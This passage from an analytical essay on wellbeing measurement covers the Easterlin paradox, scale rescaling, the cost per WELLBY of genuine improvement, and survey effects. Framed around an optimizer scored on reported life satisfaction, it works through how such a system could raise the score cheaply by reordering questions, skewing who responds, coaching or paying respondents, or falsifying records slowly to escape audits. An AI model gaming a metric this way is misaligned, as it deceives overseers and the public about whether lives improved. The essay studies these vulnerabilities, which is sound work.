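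The model describes differences between people or countries better than growth over time. O'Connor argues that if it held over time, happiness would rise fastest in poor countries as they grow, and the long-run data don't show that. If part of b comes from being ahead of other people, growth that everyone shares will add less satisfaction than the table shows. But in every row of the table, growth will still take several generations to raise satisfaction by one point.

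### The meaning of a 7

All of this assumes that people use the scale the same way over time. Reported satisfaction could also stay flat because people's lives got better but they began rating them more strictly. This change in what people mean by a given number is called rescaling.

The top rung in the ladder question is the best possible life for the respondent, which the economist Angus Deaton called "a shifting standard that will move upwards with rising living standards". An American who placed herself on rung 7 in 1959 was not imagining a life with antidepressants, cheap flights and a good chance of reaching 85. Her granddaughter may have all three and still answer 7, because she can imagine an even better life.

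Prati and Senik separate this from the treadmill explanation with two formulas. Let c be a person's circumstances, c̄ her aspirations, h how satisfied she really is, and LS the number she reports:

treadmill: LS = f(h(c, c̄))

rescaling: LS = f(h(c), c̄)

In the treadmill explanation, higher aspirations make her less satisfied, while in the rescaling explanation they change only how she turns her satisfaction into a number. Both can produce exactly the same answers, and Prati and Senik say no study has definitively separated them. Both could also be happening at once.

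They write the rescaled answer as

LS = (h − k) / d

where k is how far the whole scale has shifted upward, and d is how far it has stretched. If real satisfaction is 8 on the old scale and the scale shifts up by 2, she answers 6. If it stretches by 10% instead, she answers 7.3.

Prati and Senik use people's memories to estimate k or d. In 1959, Americans rated their lives at 6.58 on average. In 1964, another sample rated their current lives at 6.81 and their lives five years earlier at 5.92. If they remembered correctly, a life rated 6.58 in 1959 was rated only 5.92 in 1964, so the scale had either shifted by 0.66 points or stretched by 11%. On the 1959 scale, the 6.81 would be about 7.5.

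Prati and Senik repeat this step through 2008, with a small correction for faulty memory. If the scale only stretched, average satisfaction in 2008 was 17.2 on the 1959 scale, about two and a half times its starting level. If the scale only shifted, satisfaction roughly doubled. GDP per head almost tripled over the same period, so on this reading there is no paradox.

The weak point of this argument is its reliance on memory. Easterlin explained the same gap by saying that people can't recall how satisfied they were, so they remember how little they had and judge it by what they want now. If he is right, the past looks worse in hindsight and the scale hasn't changed. Prati and Senik measured the memory bias by asking 1,647 Americans about their lives twice, two weeks apart, and found that people marked their recent past down by 0.12 points. They then assume that the bias is no bigger after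 five years. Their main test of this assumption uses people's recall of their income over one or two years, but income is much easier to remember than satisfaction.

The correction depends heavily on how accurately people remember. In Prati and Senik's American data, the gap between what people had reported and what others later remembered averages about 0.8 points per five-year step. A memory bias of that size would eliminate the correction in the version where the scale shifts. Prati and Senik test biases of up to 0.6 and still find a rise, but the steep climb to 17.2 shouldn't be taken literally.

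The same method gives more believable results for bad times. Ukrainians rated their lives about the same on the ladder in 2023, during the Russian invasion, as in 2018, but their corrected scores fell by about two points. In France, the raw scores made 2020 one of the happiest years on record despite the lockdowns, while the corrected scores fell. It is hard to believe that Ukrainians were no worse off during the war, so some rescaling probably took place there.

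### Life events and exits

Another test, which doesn't rely on memories, uses events whose effect on satisfaction should stay the same over time. If the scale has stretched, so that each point now covers a larger change in satisfaction, losing a job should lower reported satisfaction by fewer points today than it did in the 1990s.

*Scaling the Easterlin Paradox* (Harrison, 2025) tracks how much five life events changed reported satisfaction, using about 650,000 German observations from 1991 to 2022. Their average effect fell by about 35% over that period. If the events' true effects stayed constant and the lowest score kept the same meaning, a reported 7.4 in recent years would equal about 11 on the scale of the early 1990s.

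But not all the effects shrank. The effect of unemployment roughly halved, from −0.6 to −0.3 points, and the gain from moving in with a partner also fell, while the effects of separation and of a partner's death held steady. If each point on the scale had come to cover a wider range of satisfaction, all four effects should have shrunk. Harrison replies that the estimates for separation and bereavement are less precise, which is true, but the real effect of bereavement also seems the least likely to have changed in thirty years. Unemployment may hurt less than it did, perhaps because people expect to find work again sooner.

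People's behaviour is another check on the satisfaction they report. *The scientific value of numerical measures of human feelings* (Kaiser and Oswald, 2022) followed tens of thousands of people in three countries and found that low scores predict "get-me-out-of-here" actions, such as leaving a job, a partner or a neighbourhood. According to Scientific American's *How People Rate Pizza, Jobs and Relationships Is Surprisingly Predictive*, workers who rated their job satisfaction 2 out of 7 had a 25% chance of quitting in the next quarter, compared with 10% for those who rated it 6.

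Harrison's earlier essay, *Some evidence that people aren't getting happier over time*, tests whether this link between low scores and exits has weakened. If the scale has shifted so that someone who reports a 3 today would once have reported a 5, she has less reason to leave than someone who reported a 3 in the past, and low scores should predict fewer exits than they once did. Harrison found that the link had stayed the same or become slightly stronger, and took this as evidence against rescaling.

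Readers of the essay objected that a stretched scale could produce roughly the result Harrison saw. Suppose the chance of divorce is 40% minus one percentage point for every point of real satisfaction. If the scale stretches until each reported point stands for two real ones, each reported point lowers the chance of divorce by two percentage points, so the link between reported satisfaction and divorce gets stronger. Harrison accepted that the result is weak evidence against a shift and provides little evidence about a stretch. Another reader pointed out that if other jobs and partners have improved as well, people might leave as readily as before even though their own lives are better.

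So Harrison's two tests are compatible, because the scale may have stretched without shifting, though they don't establish much. Some rescaling is likely, especially when conditions change as sharply as they did in Ukraine, but nobody has a reliable figure for how much of the last fifty years' progress it has hidden.

### A hidden gain earns nothing

The difference between the treadmill and rescaling doesn't affect an optimizer scored on reported satisfaction, because the score is flat either way, but it matters a great deal to everyone else. On the treadmill, people really are no more satisfied, so growth is a poor way to raise satisfaction, as the flat score indicates, whereas under rescaling people are more satisfied but the score doesn't rise.

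Suppose everyone's satisfaction rises by 15%, from 7 to 8.05 on the old scale, and the best life people can imagine also improves by 15%, from 10 to 11.5. Everyone still answers 7, because 8.05 is 70% of 11.5. The improvement may have taken few resources for the good it did, but it added no points to the index.

The optimizer would do better to help a smaller group. If people set their scale by what they see around them, a programme for a few thousand families won't change anyone's idea of the best possible life, and the families' gains will show up in their answers. But a scale that has already stretched makes those gains look smaller. If Harrison's estimate is right, a gain that would have added one point in the early 1990s now adds about 0.65, so raising the score by one point takes a gain about one and a half times as large as it did then.

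Rescaling makes it harder for an optimizer to raise its score by improving lives, but no harder to raise it by falsifying records, because a falsified record adds the same number of points whatever people now mean by them. Rescaling also hides harm. If people lower their idea of a good life as conditions get worse, as Ukrainians seem to have done, an optimizer could let their lives deteriorate and lose very little on its score.

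## What does one point of life satisfaction cost to produce?

Economists call a point-year (one extra point for one person for one year) a WELLBY, short for wellbeing-year. Someone who rises from 6 to 7 and stays there for two years gains 2 WELLBYs, and so do four people who each gain half a point for a year. Dividing a programme's cost by the WELLBYs it produces gives a price for real improvement, which is high according to premise 2.

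One point is a large gain in life satisfaction. In *Giving to others*, a chapter of the 2025 World Happiness Report, Plant, McGuire and colleagues estimate that even depression is associated with a loss of only 1.3 points in rich countries.

### From a trial to a price

The calculation needs five numbers:

cost per WELLBY = C / (N × e × T + S)

C is the total cost, N is the number of people reached, e is their average gain in points, and T is the number of years the gain lasts. S is the gain to other people, mostly household members of those reached.

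Action for Happiness, a British charity, ran a six-session course in wellbeing skills. In a randomised trial with 146 people, the course raised life satisfaction by about 1 point at the two-month follow-up. It cost £80 a head. The economists who priced it assumed that the gain stayed constant for a year and then vanished, and they counted nothing for families. For 1,000 participants, that gives

£80,000 / (1,000 × 1 × 1 + 0) = £80 per WELLBY

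T is the least certain number here, because none of the data in this calculation extend beyond two months. If the gain disappeared straight after the follow-up, T would be one sixth of a year and each WELLBY would cost £480. If the gain halved every year, like the gain from the pay rise in the earlier example, each participant would eventually gain 2 WELLBYs, at £40 each. The cost also depends on S, and would fall from the original £80 to £64 if every participant had a partner who gained a quarter of a point for the year.

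Household gains are part of the estimates for psychotherapy in sub-Saharan Africa, where two charities train lay people to treat depression and anxiety. Friendship Bench, in Zimbabwe, spends $17 per patient and produces 0.80 WELLBYs, according to Plant and colleagues. StrongMinds, in Uganda and Zambia, spends $45 and produces 1.80. That makes $21 and $25 per WELLBY. The effect on patients comes from 84 trials of therapy in poorer countries, combined with trials and monitoring data from the charities' own programmes. The effect on their families comes from only six studies. (Therapy may also change how patients judge their lives, which complicates its status as real improvement.)

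### What a WELLBY is worth

The British government values a WELLBY, one extra point of life satisfaction for a year, at £13,000 in 2019 prices, with a range from £10,000 to £16,000. This figure estimates how much money people would give up for the extra point, not how much it costs to produce.

HM Treasury's *Wellbeing Guidance for Appraisal* (2021) bases the bottom of the range on the value the government already places on a year of good health, and the top on the link between income and satisfaction. In the logarithmic model from the previous section, a small rise ΔM in an income of M adds b × ΔM / M points. One point is therefore worth M / b. The Treasury uses average earnings of £30,673 and a b of 1.96, which gives £15,649.

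That b is far above the estimates of 0.1 to 0.6 from research on national income. With a b of 0.3, the same formula would value a WELLBY at about £102,000. When money raises satisfaction less, it takes more money to equal the value of one point, so anyone who accepts the Easterlin paradox should find £13,000 much too low. The Treasury has still kept its figure. HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026), the government's manual for appraising public spending, refers officials to the wellbeing guidance for the current value. Hansard's *Green Book Wellbeing Guidance* (2026) records that when an MP asked in June 2026 whether the Chancellor planned to update that guidance, she announced no update.

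### What health spending produces

What Works Centre for Wellbeing's *Wellbeing in policy* (2020) bases its estimate of the cost of producing a WELLBY on the NHS, Britain's public health service, because researchers know a good deal about what NHS spending achieves. Health economists measure those benefits in QALYs, or years of life in full health. One influential estimate puts the NHS's marginal cost of producing a QALY at £12,936, and the health department uses £15,000. If a QALY is worth 6 WELLBYs, the £15,000 figure works out to £2,500 per WELLBY, about a fifth of the value the Treasury places on one.

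But the factor of 6 applies to an extra year of *life*. *WELLBY cost-benefit analyses, principles and examples* (Frijters and Krekel, 2022) explains that a very healthy person scores about 8, and that people are roughly indifferent between living and not living at about 2. A year of life gained is therefore worth about 6 points. Moving a living person from the bottom of the health scale (a QALY of 0) to full health for a year adds only 2 to 3 points.

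An optimizer scored on the national average is rewarded for improving people's health but hardly at all for extending their lives. If a hospital saves a patient who then scores 5 in a country that averages 6.5, the average goes down slightly. If we count only better health, at 2.5 WELLBYs per QALY, the £15,000 cost of a QALY works out to £6,000 per WELLBY.

Economists also dispute the cost of a QALY. Zamora and Towse (2022) list estimates for the English NHS that range from £5,000 to £18,317. At those figures, producing a WELLBY through better health would cost between £2,000 and about £7,300.

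### Cheap and dear levers

The simplest way to help a poor family is to give it money. In *A systematic review and meta-analysis of the impact of cash transfers*, McGuire, Kaiser and Bach-Mortensen (2022) found that recipients in low- and middle-income countries were still better off an average of two years later, by 0.13 standard deviations on wellbeing and 0.07 on mental health. The review covered 45 studies and 116,999 people, so the effect is well established. But it's small, with a gain in wellbeing of about a quarter of a point on a 0 to 10 scale with a standard deviation of 2. Larger transfers had larger effects.

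GiveDirectly, a charity that hands out $1,000 at a time, produces a WELLBY for $132 on the estimate of Plant and colleagues, who count eight years of benefits. Their chapter also contains most of what anyone has published on the price of other levers. These are some of their figures, in US dollars:

| Lever | Place | Cost per WELLBY | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign against lead in cosmetics | Ghana | $9 | Two non-randomised studies |
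| Therapy from lay counsellors | Zimbabwe | $21 | Many trials |
| Cash transfers of $1,000 | Poorer countries | $132 | Twelve studies, with trials |
| Free weekly community runs | UK | $206 | Non-randomised studies |
| Football, tutoring and counselling for pupils | UK | $8,691 | Matched comparison, 153 pupils |
| Cash for homeless people | Canada | $19,994 | One trial, 115 people |
| Guide dogs | UK | $40,767 | Rough estimate from small studies |
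| Extending winter fuel payments to older people | UK | $100,000 | Policy estimate |

Among interventions with a net cost, the most expensive costs about 11,000 times as much per WELLBY as the cheapest. Some policies save money overall. Publicly funded psychotherapy in the UK, for example, saves the government more than it spends, so improving lives is not always expensive.

### How far the prices can be trusted

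The Happier Lives Institute's *Living review of WELLBY cost-effectiveness analyses* updates the charity comparison to 2026. Across 24 evaluations, nine charities in poorer countries average $30 per WELLBY and fifteen British ones average $1,204. These are geometric means, which give less weight to very expensive cases. A simple average of the fifteen British costs would be about $2,700.

Four groups of evaluators produced these figures, and their averages range from $28 for the institute's own evaluations to $2,361 for those of Pro Bono Economics, a British organisation. The institute's estimates may be generous, because it counts gains to the household, which the other evaluators usually leave out, and Plant and colleagues admit that data on such gains barely exist. But it also marks its results down for publication bias and weak evidence, which the others rarely do. It also looked for cost-effective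 charities in poor countries, while the others mostly evaluated British charities that had asked to be evaluated or were convenient to study. State of Life, another British evaluator, has assessed only one charity that works in poorer countries, and that charity was the cheapest of the three it assessed.

The conversion between scales is a bigger problem for this argument. Many therapy trials measure symptoms of depression, not life satisfaction. The institute expresses the improvement in standard deviations and multiplies by 2 to get points on the 0 to 10 scale, which treats a change in distress as equal to a change in satisfaction. A charity donor may accept that, but an optimizer is rewarded only if the patients give higher answers to the satisfaction question. If those answers move half as much as the symptoms, each point costs twice as much.

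Most of the British estimates are not based on a randomised trial, and many assume that the benefit lasts exactly one year. The estimated costs could easily be wrong by a factor of five. An error that large could reorder neighbouring rows of the table, but it would hardly close a fortyfold gap between poor and rich countries.

### Why the cheap gains run out

A government that wants to raise its own country's average can use very little of this. Therapy in Zimbabwe costs $21 per WELLBY, for example, but it doesn't raise average life satisfaction in Britain.

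The cost of producing a WELLBY by giving people money depends heavily on their income. The Treasury's formula for the value of a WELLBY, M / b, also gives this cost, because it is the extra income a person needs for one more point. Someone who earns a thirtieth as much needs a thirtieth of the money. For a Briton on average earnings, with a b of 0.3, the cost is the £102,000 worked out above. That may be too low. Because people compare incomes, the What Works Centre for Wellbeing's paper proposes counting only 25% of the benefit of extra private consumption, which raises the cost to about £409,000.

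Other interventions also work best on people who are doing badly. HM Treasury's wellbeing guidance cites evidence that people with low wellbeing gain more from cultural activities and green spaces than other people. Plant and colleagues explain the top charities' success in much the same way, saying that these charities treat serious problems in some of the worst-off people in the world. A charity can also run out of ways to use more money well. Once a therapy service has treated the severely depressed people who came forward, it has to find those who didn't, or treat people with milder problems, who have less to gain.

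Frijters and Krekel say that a government that cared only about wellbeing would rank its policies by WELLBYs per pound and fund them from the top until the budget ran out. The last policy funded sets the marginal cost of a WELLBY. In Britain, psychotherapy would come first, since it pays for itself. Community policing might come soon after. Layard's *A waste of taxpayers' money?* puts its benefits at up to 12 times its cost, which would mean about £1,100 per WELLBY if he valued each one at £13,000. Better health through the NHS would follow at around £6,000 per WELLBY.

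Jobs are further down the list than one might expect. The Welsh government spent £18.2 million on traineeships for 15,917 young jobseekers, which raised their chance of finding work by 10 percentage points and so put about 1,600 extra people in work. British estimates suggest that unemployment lowers life satisfaction by 0.46 points, apart from the effect of lost income. If each job lasted a year, the scheme produced about 730 WELLBYs at about £25,000 each. If each lasted five years, the cost was about £5,000 per WELLBY. Frijters and Krekel, who also count wages and effects on families, judge the scheme worth its cost. But most trainees would have found work anyway or didn't find it, and the government paid for them too. Some trainees may also have taken jobs that would have gone to others. The 2026 Green Book tells officials to assume that a proposal creates no extra employment nationally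 unless there is strong evidence that it does.

The country in the first section has 50 million adults and an average life satisfaction of 6.5. If 10% of them are depressed, and therapy restores half of these people to the satisfaction of everyone else, a gain of 1.3 points each, the average rises by 0.065. Finding a job for every unemployed person adds the 0.05 worked out earlier. These are two of the best things the government could do, and together they would still leave the average almost 0.9 points short of 7.5. The rest has to come largely from people who have work and are not depressed.

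Raising average life satisfaction by one point for one year takes 50 million WELLBYs. At £6,000 each, that costs £300 billion, or £6,000 per adult, and the government must pay much of it again every year if the gains fade. At the lower figure of £2,500 each, it still costs £125 billion. Both totals are probably too low, because later WELLBYs are likely to cost more than the first. Premise 2 is false for the first few hundredths of a point, which are cheap or even free, but it is very plausible for a full point in a rich country.

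No government has tried to buy a full point of life satisfaction, so this conclusion is an extrapolation, and a different extrapolation gives a very different result. If the £80 happiness course really adds one point for a year, a government could send all 50 million adults on it for £4 billion.

Such sums can mislead, as another British programme shows. In 2020 the NHS recruited volunteers to help people through the pandemic, and Frijters and Krekel estimate that 250,000 of them gained 0.17 points each, at a total cost of £3.1 million. If each gain is counted as lasting a full year, that is £73 per WELLBY, even cheaper than the course. But if every British adult volunteered and gained as much, the average would rise by only 0.17 points, and nobody can gain a full point by joining six times. The programme also depended on having people who needed help, and on volunteers who were eager to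 come forward in an emergency.

The happiness course had a measured gain of a full point, so it avoids the problem of a small effect. But the evidence is one trial of 146 people, with a follow-up at two months, and the charity has since moved its courses online. People who sign up probably want to change something about their lives and expect the course to help. A government that sent everyone would include tens of millions of people who never asked for the course, and no trial has measured its effect on them.

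## How far can an answer be moved without changing the life behind it?

At £6,000 per WELLBY, raising the life satisfaction of 50 million adults by half a point for one year costs £150 billion. Premise 3 is that changing their answers costs much less. Some of the best evidence for it comes from a polling company that accidentally shifted its own scores by about half a point.

### Gallup's political questions

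In January 2008, Gallup began phoning 1,000 randomly chosen Americans a day to ask about their health and wellbeing. Because it was an election year, Gallup asked some political questions before the ladder question. In *Adjustments to Gallup-Healthways Life Evaluation Scores*, Gallup describes them as "fairly innocuous". Interviewers asked which party people identified with, how likely they were to vote and, for some months, whether they approved of the president.

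The economist Angus Deaton used these interviews in *The Financial Crisis and the Well-Being of America* (2012) to study the effects of the crisis, but the scores were very hard to explain. The raw averages had more than recovered by the spring of 2009, while unemployment was still rising. The largest change in three years was a jump on 6 April 2009. Deaton estimated that a real improvement of that size would have required GDP per head to more than double. The main events that day were an earthquake in Italy, a US defence budget and a country music award.

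The jump came from the questionnaire. Since 6 January, Gallup had been randomly assigning half its respondents to hear political questions first, as before, and the other half to go straight to the ladder. Over the next three months and about 90,000 interviews, the group asked about politics first placed themselves about 0.6 of a rung lower. On 6 April, interviewers began asking that group, just before the ladder, whether they were satisfied with their personal life, and the gap fell to less than 0.1. In August, Gallup cut the political questions from two to one, and the gap disappeared.

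Because the political questions went to a random group of respondents, the two groups' lives were equally good on average, so the whole 0.6-rung difference was in how people answered. Unemployed Americans in the same data scored 0.8 of a rung below people with full-time jobs, so three quarters of the population would have to lose their jobs to lower the average by 0.6. Using the coefficient of 0.3 from the worked example on growth, income would have to grow about sevenfold to raise the average by that much, which takes a century at 2% a year.

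In the abstract of the lecture version, *The financial crisis and the well-being of Americans*, Deaton writes that the effect of the political questions "dwarfs" the effects of even the worst of the crisis. In the text, he puts it at about the same size as the fall in the ladder score during 2008. The text is more accurate about the worst months, but "dwarfs" fits the longer period. After Deaton corrected for the political questions, the average fell only from 7.07 in January 2008 to 6.99 in December 2010. The fall predicted from lost income and jobs is just 0.06, a tenth of the effect of the political questions.

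Gallup's own correction, which raised the estimated 2008 average from 6.5 to 6.8, is half the gap in the experiment. Gallup had no unaffected group for 2008, so it based the correction on what people said later in the interview about their standard of living. Those answers had shifted too. In the experiment, people who had heard the political questions were 3.6 percentage points less likely to say they were satisfied with their standard of living, even though about sixteen other questions came in between. Gallup tried to allow for this, but the experiment is still the more direct measurement.

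### Could the same trick raise a score?

Gallup's error was unintentional, and it lowered the score. An office that already asks its life satisfaction question first, as the OECD advises, has no political questions ahead of it to remove. To raise the score this way, it would need to add earlier questions that push answers up.

There is some evidence that an earlier survey question can change how people rate their own lives. Deaton and Stone (2016), in *Understanding context effects for a measure of life evaluation*, found that a question about the direction of the country lowered these ratings only among people who disapproved of that direction. Among African Americans, a question about President Obama's performance raised the ratings. A popular government might therefore raise ratings slightly by asking about itself first, and an office that knew each respondent's sympathies could choose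 the question most likely to raise that person's rating.

Changing the order of questions usually has little effect, though. Lucas (2018), in *Reevaluating the Strengths and Weaknesses of Self-Report Measures of Subjective Well-Being*, cites a meta-analysis by Schimmack and Oishi that found mostly small differences when a question about one part of life, such as health or dating, came before the question about life as a whole. Schimmack and Oishi attribute this to people thinking of their health and relationships anyway, and ignoring things like local buses even when an interviewer has just mentioned them. Lucas treats the Gallup result as an exception whose mechanism nobody has established.

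An optimizer can try many versions of a questionnaire and keep the one that scores best, without knowing why it works. Answers to the ladder question have a standard deviation of about 2 points, so an office needs about 6,300 respondents per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 between two versions. At Gallup's pace, it could survey both groups in less than two weeks. But each change raises the average only once, so the office would need a new one for every further rise.

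The remedy is less dependable than Gallup's experience suggests. Stone, Walentynowicz and colleagues (2022) reproduced the effect of a political question among 4,500 people recruited online. They tested three ways of removing it, using extra questions or a text to redirect people's attention, and one worked. In a second, nationally representative sample of 906 people, the effect appeared again but the remedy failed. That failure isn't conclusive, because a partial remedy would be hard to detect in a sample that small.

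### Who asks, and who answers

People also answer differently depending on whether they are talking to an interviewer or filling in a form. In *How do Modes of Data Collection Affect the Measurement of Demographic Key Indicators?*, Lück, Schumann and colleagues (2026) separate two reasons why telephone and web surveys might produce different results. Different people may take part, or the same people may give different answers. They expect people to report higher life satisfaction in face-to-face interviews, because an interviewer's presence adds pressure to give a respectable answer.

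Telephone interviews seem to have a similar effect. When one large company randomly assigned employees to a telephone or web survey, the telephone group rated their health insurance 7.32 on average and the web group rated it 6.88, according to *Following Up Nonrespondents to an Online Weight Management Intervention*. The telephone group also rated their own health higher. In a German pilot described in *Mode differences in a mixed-mode health interview survey among adults*, fewer people reported poor wellbeing by telephone than on paper, even after the researchers adjusted for differences in who took part. The share reporting very good wellbeing was about the same. So people who are doing badly may be the ones who change their answers when they speak to an interviewer.

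A later German comparison supports this. In *Health monitoring at the Robert Koch Institute*, symptoms of depression and anxiety were more common in a panel that people mostly completed on their own than in a telephone survey, especially among women and younger adults. The questionnaires also differed, so the gap can't be attributed entirely to the use of the telephone.

None of these studies quantifies how much switching to the telephone raises reported life satisfaction, though a few tenths of a point is plausible. Interviewers cost more than web forms, but for a survey of 5,000 people the extra cost is negligible compared with the cost of improving lives.

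An office can also raise its average without changing a single answer, by changing who responds. Suppose half the population would answer 5 and the other half 8, for a true average of 6.5. If 10% of the unhappier half take part and 20% of the happier half, the survey average is

(0.10 × 5 + 0.20 × 8) / (0.10 + 0.20) = 7.0

That raises the average by half a point without changing anyone's life. For the average to reach 7.5, the happier half would have to respond five times as often as the other half. The office could create a smaller imbalance by giving up after one unanswered call, if unhappy people are harder to reach, or by sending a long and cheerful invitation. Weighting corrects the sample for things the office knows about everybody, such as age and region, but it can't correct for differences in happiness among people of the same age and region, because the office learns how happy people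 are only from those who answer.

The official British survey's 17% response rate leaves plenty of room for this. It would also be hard to prove, because an office with a shrinking budget has honest reasons to make fewer calls.

### Good moods and bad news

For about thirty years, respondents themselves looked like an even easier target. In 1983, the psychologists Norbert Schwarz and Gerald Clore asked people to write about pleasant or unpleasant life events, then asked how satisfied they were with their lives in what seemed to be an unrelated task. People who had written about pleasant events reported much higher satisfaction. In a second study, people contacted in good weather reported higher satisfaction than people contacted in bad weather, but the difference disappeared when the researchers drew attention to the cause of their mood. Later experiments found that people also reported higher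 satisfaction after a football team won than after it drew, and in a pleasant room than in an unpleasant one.

If those results hold, a ministry could raise its national score by polling on sunny days. But Yap and colleagues, whose work Lucas reviews, found that the experiments averaged only 11 people per group and reported effects of 1 to 2.5 standard deviations. On a national survey, effects that large would be 2 to 5 points, while depression lowers a person's score by 1.3.

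The published effects on reported satisfaction are too large to make sense even under the theory behind them. According to that theory, writing about a happy memory affects reported satisfaction only by improving a person's mood. If the exercise improves mood by one standard deviation, and each standard deviation of mood adds 0.4 standard deviations to reported satisfaction, then the exercise can raise reported satisfaction by only 0.4 standard deviations. But the published effects were at least as large as the usual effect of such exercises on mood itself.

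Yap and colleagues ran nine replications with five to ten times as many people as the original studies. The average effect was about 0.15 standard deviations, less than a tenth of the original average. That is roughly 0.3 points on a national survey. Since the classic design compares a good mood with a bad one, the gain over an ordinary mood is probably closer to half that.

Mood appears to have even less influence in larger datasets. Lucas and Lawless found no systematic effect of weather on life satisfaction in a sample of almost a million Americans. In Deaton's data, people smile more and worry less at weekends, but the average ladder score is the same every day of the week. Cheering up respondents before an interview would therefore be a weak way to corrupt their answers, raising scores by only a tenth or two of a point.

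News may move answers further. Deaton's corrected ladder scores followed the American stock market closely from 2008 to 2010, although most Americans had no financial stake in it. The crisis also lowered satisfaction with living standards about twice as much among people on lower incomes, who are less likely to own shares. Deaton suspects that the market became the country's main indicator of how things were going, and that media coverage spread the same fears to a large part of the population. This is only a correlation over three unusual years, and people may have been correctly foreseeing trouble for themselves. But it suggests that what people hear about the world can change how they rate their own lives. A government that controls the coverage might spread reassurance the same way, and a broadcast can reach everyone in the sample without the broadcaster knowing who they are.

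### What people admit

A respondent can also report a number he doesn't believe, and some do this without any encouragement. In *Do People Report Happiness Accurately?*, Andreoni, Bernheim and Jia (2024) asked people in relationships to imagine breaking up within the next week. They asked them how happy they would feel two months later, on a scale from 1 to 7, and what they would answer if a survey asked them.

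For 49% of people, the answer they expected to give was higher than the happiness they expected to feel, and for 13% it was lower. On average, people expected to overstate their happiness by 0.57, which would be almost a full point on a scale from 0 to 10. The figures for the death of a loved one were similar, with 43% expecting to overstate their happiness and 10% to understate it. People who had recently been through a break-up or a bereavement reported similar differences when they looked back, though there were far fewer of them. People expected to report about what they felt after a promotion or getting a dream job.

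The method relies on people's own reports of how unreliable their reports are, so Andreoni and colleagues tested it on a task where they knew roughly what honest answers would average. They asked 202 people to flip a coin ten times in private and paid them 10 cents for every head they reported. Honest reports would average about 5 heads, and the actual average was 5.59. They then described the task to 212 other people and asked what they would report. The average was 5.57, so the second group predicted the first group's dishonesty almost exactly. This is reassuring, but the motive for lying here was money, and people lie about break-ups for other reasons, such as pride or not wanting pity.

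Because people tend to cover up misfortune, some of the recovery that surveys show after a bad event may only be a change in what people are willing to say. The earlier evidence on adaptation may therefore make people look more resilient than they are. An optimizer also loses less of its score than it should when people suffer such misfortunes, and gains less than it should by preventing them.

The coin experiment also gives a rough idea of what it costs to pay people for dishonest answers. A ministry that offered 5,000 respondents 10 cents for each point of life satisfaction they reported would spend about $3,500. If the respondents inflated their answers as much as the coin flippers did, the average would rise by 0.59. The analogy is loose, since people may feel differently about lying to a government than to a researcher, and the payments would be hard to keep secret. But the estimated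 cost would have to be too low by a factor of many thousands before improving lives was comparably cheap.

Coaching doesn't even require payments. An official can tell residents which answer to give, as officials in the Chinese province of Jiangsu reportedly did.

### A 5 that becomes an 8

Changing the record takes the least effort. In a survey of 5,000 people, a clerk could raise the average by 0.6 by adding 3 points to each of 1,000 entries. Someone who controls the processing software could do the same with one line of code. The main deterrents are the difficulty of keeping the change secret and the penalty if somebody finds out.

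Falsified unemployment figures are risky because other records, such as benefit claims and tax returns, may contradict them. For a wellbeing report, no such record exists. Lucas contrasts it with self-reported height or school grades, which a researcher can check against a tape measure or a transcript. Andreoni and colleagues make the same point with a formula:

r = h + b

Here r is reported happiness, h is real happiness, and b is the error. We can learn little about the average size of b from a strong correlation between r and h. Yet researchers usually defend happiness data by showing that r correlates with things that ought to accompany happiness, such as smiling, good health or the opinion of friends. If a clerk added half a point to every record, every correlation with income, health and divorce would stay the same, and the data would still pass all the standard checks.

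Asking a respondent again doesn't show whether an individual report was corrupted, either. In one study that Lucas cites, people answered the same life satisfaction question at the beginning and end of a one-hour interview, and the two answers correlated at only 0.62. With a standard deviation of 2 points, about one in ten honest respondents would change their answer by 3 points or more within the hour. If a man whose record shows an 8 tells an auditor 5, he may have changed his mind.

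Large-scale falsification is easier to notice, because random changes of mind cancel out in an average. An auditor who re-interviewed a few hundred people could detect a shift of half a point, provided the office had kept their names. Past values of the index might also reveal the falsification. Deaton became suspicious of the Gallup scores because they jumped on a day when no event could explain it, but he had a new average every day. An annual survey gives an analyst far fewer values to compare, and someone who added 0.05 points each year would raise the score by half a point in a decade without causing a jump.

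### Where helping ends and tampering begins

When an optimizer changes how someone feels or thinks about her life, and she sincerely reports being more satisfied as a result, it's hard to say whether that counts as corruption.

Suppose four women who rated their lives 4 now answer 6. The index rises by the same amount for each of them, but the causes differ. The first was depressed and believed that her friends couldn't stand her. In therapy she learned that this was false, and she started seeing them again. The second, her neighbour, changed her answer after a year of broadcasts telling her that people like her should be grateful for what they have. The third took a drug that lifted her mood. The fourth still thinks her life is a 4, but the village head told her to say 6.

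The fourth case is corruption on any account, because she doesn't believe her own answer. Philosophers have proposed several tests for the other three.

Amartya Sen, an economist and philosopher, worried about people who are hungry, ill and badly housed but report being happy. In a passage that Deaton quotes, Sen describes someone who has "learned to have 'realistic' desires and to take pleasures in small mercies". Sen thought it a serious moral mistake to conclude that such a person has lost little. He thought we should look beyond people's satisfaction to how they live and what they can do. Therapy passes this test if the patient can work, sleep and see her friends again. The broadcasts fail it because the neighbour's life is as hard as before. The drug also fails if it changes only mood, though it still has some value for Sen because he accepts that happiness is good in itself.

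How much Sen's worry applies to life satisfaction is partly an empirical question. Deaton points out that many people in very poor countries report having been happy the day before but don't rate their lives highly. Average ladder scores in Togo, Benin and Chad were between 3 and 4, compared with about 8 in Denmark. Poor people evidently recognize that their lives are going badly when someone asks about life as a whole, so Sen's contented poor are less of a problem for wellbeing surveys as they stand. The surveys are still vulnerable to an optimizer that sets out to produce such people.

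In his 1983 book *Sour Grapes*, the Norwegian social theorist Jon Elster examined how people come to want less. The title comes from the fable of the fox that can't reach the grapes and decides they are sour. Elster calls a preference adaptive when it shrinks to fit what a person can get, through a process she neither chose nor noticed. He distinguishes this from deliberately learning to want less, as a Stoic or a monk might. So a man who gives up on a career after careful thought, and is happier for it, has improved his life, but a man whom the broadcasts have worn down until he no longer wants one has not. Elster's test doesn't help much with the drug, which changes a person's mood without necessarily changing what she wants.

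The philosopher Wayne Sumner combined the two concerns in *Welfare, Happiness, and Ethics* (1996). He defines wellbeing as informed and autonomous satisfaction with one's life. Satisfaction is informed if it would survive learning the relevant facts about one's life, and autonomous if it rests on values that don't come from manipulation or indoctrination. A patient who understands her treatment meets both conditions, as does a woman who knowingly takes a mood drug and would still call her life good after thinking about what the drug does. If someone had put the drug in her drinking water, she might well take back her answer when she found out.

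Applied to the cases, the tests give these results:

| How the score rises | Sen | Elster | Sumner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy the patient understands | Improvement if she can do more | Improvement | Improvement |
| Deciding for oneself to want less | Doubtful if life stays hard | Improvement | Improvement |
| Broadcasts that lower expectations | Corruption | Corruption | Corruption if they mislead or manipulate |
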